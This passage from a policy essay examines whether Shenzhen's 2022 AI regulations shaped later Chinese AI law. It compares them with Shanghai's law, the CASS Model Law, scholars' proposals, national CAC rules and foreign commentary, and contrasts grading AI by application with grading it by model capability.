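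The forecast is based on a well-known pattern in Chinese policymaking, in which a city tries a rule, other places copy it, and the central government adopts what has worked. Lu Xu, a specialist in Chinese law at Lancaster University, described this pattern to the news site Domino Theory in 2026, speaking about China in general, not the Shenzhen law. Xu said local experiments have been part of policymaking since the reforms of the 1980s and 1990s and help the central government choose what to apply nationally. Rules also tend to rise in legal rank, from a ministry's measures to a State Council regulation and eventually, perhaps, to a statute.

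Xu also described local governments competing to outdo their neighbours in technology. A city in such a competition may pass an AI law simply because its rival has one, without checking whether that kind of law works. Later AI laws elsewhere are therefore weak evidence of Shenzhen's influence unless they cite its law, borrow its wording or rely on its results.

### The route that self-driving cars took

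Wang and colleagues present self-driving cars as a case where local rules led to national ones. Beijing issued early guidelines for road tests, and Shanghai followed with measures that added safety and liability requirements. Three national ministries issued their own testing rules in 2018 and extended them in 2021 to trial services carrying passengers and freight. Shenzhen's regulations on intelligent and connected vehicles, which are separate from its AI regulations, took effect on 1 August 2022. Wang and colleagues call them China's first comprehensive law on autonomous vehicles. In late 2023 national ministries started a pilot programme for admitting such vehicles to the market and to public roads.

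They also write that the Shenzhen vehicle law "significantly influenced" later regulation. Their evidence is mostly that the law came first, and they do not identify a provision that passed from it into a national rule. Local rules did not always come before national ones. In their account, the ministries' 2018 rules developed "in parallel" with the local ones, and Shenzhen's draft rules for road-testing relied on the ministries' 2021 notice.

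Driverless cars nevertheless suit local trials much better than AI in general does. A company needs permission to test a driverless car on a public road, so officials know who is testing and can collect data on distances and accidents. By August 2024 Chinese authorities had issued more than 16,000 test permits and opened over 32,000 kilometres of public roads for testing. Pilot trials under Article 44 of the Shenzhen AI regulations need not produce such records, so a ministry that wanted to learn from them would have little to study.

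### Shanghai's law

Shanghai adopted its own AI law soon after Shenzhen's vote, so that law is the obvious place to look for copying. Its English text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, does not mention Shenzhen (*Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the AI Industry*, 2022), but the two laws have a similar structure.

| Subject | Shenzhen | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
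| High-risk AI | Assessment in advance and risk warnings | Management by checklist, with compliance reviews |
| Low- and medium-risk AI | Disclosure in advance, tracking afterwards | Disclosure in advance, control afterwards |
| Early trials | Low-risk products only, with further conditions | Low- and medium-risk products and services |
| Detailed rules on risk | Left to the city government | Left to the city government |
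| Explaining algorithms that involve the public interest | Required | Encouraged |
| Ethics committee | Drafts norms; assesses and supervises companies | Drafts norms, assesses risks and gives advice |

Shenzhen's draft had been public for fourteen months when Shanghai voted, so Shanghai's legislators had time to read it. The similarities might equally come from national policy documents that both cities used. Shanghai could not have learned from how Shenzhen's law worked in practice, because that law was not yet in force.

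Shanghai's regulations also have several provisions of their own. Article 9 encourages any innovative AI activity that the law does not explicitly prohibit, and directs city departments to explore a negative list, which would name the restricted fields and leave the rest open. Article 65 mentions "sandbox regulation", meaning supervised trials under relaxed rules. It also lets departments list minor violations that they will handle with warnings and talks instead of penalties. Under Article 47, public bodies can, with approval, buy innovative products without an open tender, whereas Shenzhen's legislators dropped their plan for a procurement preference.

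The Shenzhen company with the CV-screening tool would find clearer rules in Shanghai. Article 69 of Shanghai's regulations forbids employers from setting discriminatory conditions when they use AI in recruitment, and Article 67's general ban on discrimination covers age and occupation. But Shanghai's regulations, like Shenzhen's, leave the tool's risk level open.

Later local laws fit Xu's description of competition. In its drafting note for a law on AI-powered robots, Hangzhou justified the law by citing central government policy, companies' requests for support and the city's early lead in humanoid robots. It also promised a "Hangzhou solution" for the country, much as Shenzhen had promised to explore Chinese solutions for governing AI. Both cities wanted to supply the national model, which gave each a reason to stress its originality.

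### What the national proposals used

In August 2023 a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, published an unofficial proposal for a national AI law. The articles in DigiChina's translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), do not cite Shenzhen. Like the Shenzhen law, the proposal calls for "inclusive and prudent" regulation, but that phrase is too common in Chinese policy writing to show that the team borrowed it from Shenzhen.

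The Model Law's main tool is a national negative list. Companies would need a permit to develop or provide anything on it, while providers of other AI would only have to file information with the authorities. Shenzhen's Article 66 has no such list, but Shanghai's Article 9 proposes to explore one.

Other passages in the Model Law are so close to Shanghai's law that coincidence is unlikely. Both texts call for a list of minor violations in the AI industry that officials will not punish, and both pair the list with "criticism and education". Both also encourage organisations to combine data with industry knowledge for the same four purposes, listed in the same order: designing algorithms, training models, checking products and applying them. The articles on public computing power are also similar. The two texts might share an older source, but the Model Law more probably drew directly on the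 Shanghai text. If so, provisions from Shanghai's AI law reached a proposal for national legislation within a year.

Shenzhen does appear in the scholars' debate the following year. Zhou Hui names the Shenzhen Regulations as an example of local practice in *人工智能法* (Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a set of short essays on whether China needs a national AI law. This shows that Zhou, who led the Model Law team, knew about the regulations. But Zhou mentions them together with the CAC's rules and says that existing legislation ranks too low and is too limited in its scope and methods. Zhou thus uses the Shenzhen regulations as part of the argument for a national statute and does not recommend any of their provisions.

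Zhou also says the drafting team preferred a negative list to risk grades because it worried that unclear grading standards would make it hard for companies to plan and would raise their compliance costs. Zhou does not apply this to Shenzhen, but Article 66 has exactly this problem. Under version 2.0 of the Model Law, a provider outside the negative list would have to file only if it had enough users. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, a later version by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, keeps the negative list.

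A negative list can also be vague. Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI and the commentator Mingli Shi both pointed out that the first version of the draft did not explain how officials would fill the list. Their comments appeared in Webster and Zhou's *Forum*, a collection of expert responses that DigiChina published in 2023. The draft's approach is easier for companies only once the list exists, and Shenzhen's likewise depends on implementing measures.

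Version 2.0's method is closer to Shenzhen's. Zhou Hui says it would create special AI zones and give their host cities more freedom to govern AI, as long as the national legal system stayed unified. This resembles special economic zone legislation, although Zhou does not credit Shenzhen with the idea.

### One national law with local rules

Zheng Zhifeng, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues in the same set of essays that a national law should incorporate useful lessons from local experiments with AI law. However, the Shenzhen law Zheng discusses is the one on vehicles.

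According to Xu and Zhang, the legal scholar Shen Weixing has proposed that the national legislature write common rules for all AI and that local legislatures add rules for particular uses. Xu and Zhang support the proposal and argue that it would combine a consistent framework with rules suited to fields such as medicine, finance and transport, whose risks differ.

Shenzhen's vehicle law fits this plan well, but its AI regulations do not, because their governance chapter covers AI in general, which Shen would give to the national legislature. Shenzhen could keep experimenting under Shen's plan, but on narrower subjects than it chose in 2022.

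The plan creates a problem for companies that sell the same software in many cities, since a hiring tool might have to meet different rules in Shenzhen and Shanghai. Xu and Zhang themselves warn that separate laws can lead to inconsistent standards, though they are discussing the general choice between one AI law and several. Transport is an easier case, since a city can limit a trial to certain roads.

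### National legislation in late 2026

The final step in China Briefing's forecast, adoption by the central government, is hard to test because China still had no comprehensive AI law in December 2026. The State Council put a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but according to Xu and Zhang, the national legislature's plan of September 2023 did not include one. Wang and colleagues report that the legislature's 2024 plan contained only a looser item about projects for the "healthy development" of AI.

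Qiheng Chen, a fellow at the Asia Society, told Domino Theory in 2026 that no national AI law was likely in the next few years. Chen said the government first needs to know which problems require regulation and how to compensate people whose work helps train AI models. It is also waiting to see how technological competition with the United States develops. This suggests Beijing has delayed for reasons that no city's law could resolve, so the delay is not evidence for or against Shenzhen's model.

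National lawmakers have meanwhile added AI to existing law. An article in the amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, provides for state support for AI research, training data and computing power, and for better ethical norms and closer monitoring of risks. It does not sort AI products into risk grades. The April 2026 trial measures on ethics reviews, at least in draft, relied on reviews that developers arranged themselves rather than on a single municipal committee like Shenzhen's.

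The CAC's rules are the most important national rules on AI so far, and their timing makes it unlikely that they drew much on Shenzhen's experience. The CAC finalised its rules on recommendation algorithms in December 2021 and published its draft on deep synthesis in January 2022, both before Shenzhen's legislators voted. Its rules on generative AI came in 2023, but they responded to ChatGPT and to gaps in the deep synthesis rules.

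That history comes from *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) by Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He traces the rules to Communist Party concerns about online information and to the work of scholars, journalists and companies. The companies included Tencent, Shenzhen's largest internet firm, which popularised the term "deep synthesis" as a milder name for deepfakes. Tencent thus influenced national AI rules, and Shenzhen's own law uses the same term in Article 72.

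### Attention from foreign specialists

Foreign specialists who followed Chinese AI policy paid some attention to the Shenzhen law, but less than to the CAC's rules. China Justice Observer described the draft for English readers on 14 August 2021, two weeks after the public comment period had closed. CSET published a translation in December 2022, after the law had taken effect. In its short introduction, CSET mentions both the law's promotion of the industry and its ethical rules against discrimination and invasions of privacy, but does not judge how important the law was.

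Sheehan's paper covers only national documents whose main purpose is to regulate or govern AI or algorithms. It excludes local regulations and national policies that mainly stimulate the industry. Sheehan explains that covering every policy affecting AI would make an already murky process harder to follow. The Shenzhen Regulations are a local law, so they fall outside this scope, and their promotional content would make them an awkward fit even if they were national.

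The paper calls the CAC's three sets of rules China's "most concrete and impactful" regulations on algorithms and AI, but Sheehan never mentions Shenzhen there, so this is not a verdict on the city's regulations. A comparison would probably still favour the CAC, whose rules require companies to file details of certain algorithms in a national registry and to assess their security. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app. Wang and colleagues counted over 2,500 entries in the registry as of August 2024, while Shenzhen has no comparable public record.

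DigiChina's 2023 forum gives some support to the same conclusion. None of its five commentators mentioned Shenzhen or any local AI law. Hunter Dorwart of Bird & Bird described the existing framework in terms of national rules and technical standards. But the forum was about a national proposal, so the commentators had no particular reason to discuss cities, and DigiChina may have covered the Shenzhen law elsewhere.

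### Grading applications, not models

The Shenzhen law also belongs to an earlier stage of the debate on AI risk. Legislators passed it before ChatGPT appeared, and it grades applications by risk without setting any threshold for a model's capabilities. If a company offered the same language model as a recipe assistant and as a medical adviser, Shenzhen could grade the two products differently, but the law would not impose extra duties on a model just for being more capable.

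Later proposals would regulate models as well as applications. The first Model Law placed special duties on developers of foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt for many purposes. One duty was to set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development. Jason Zhou saw this as a sign that Chinese experts shared some of the international concern about risks from the most advanced AI.

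The Scholars' Draft, an academic proposal translated in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, sets stricter duties for "critical AI." Zhang Linghan, a law professor who presented the draft in the 2024 debate, explained that this category covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI that strongly affects personal rights, and foundation models above a certain level of capability. Shenzhen's approach of grading AI by application has therefore survived in the national debate, but the draft adds a test of model capability that the city's law lacks.
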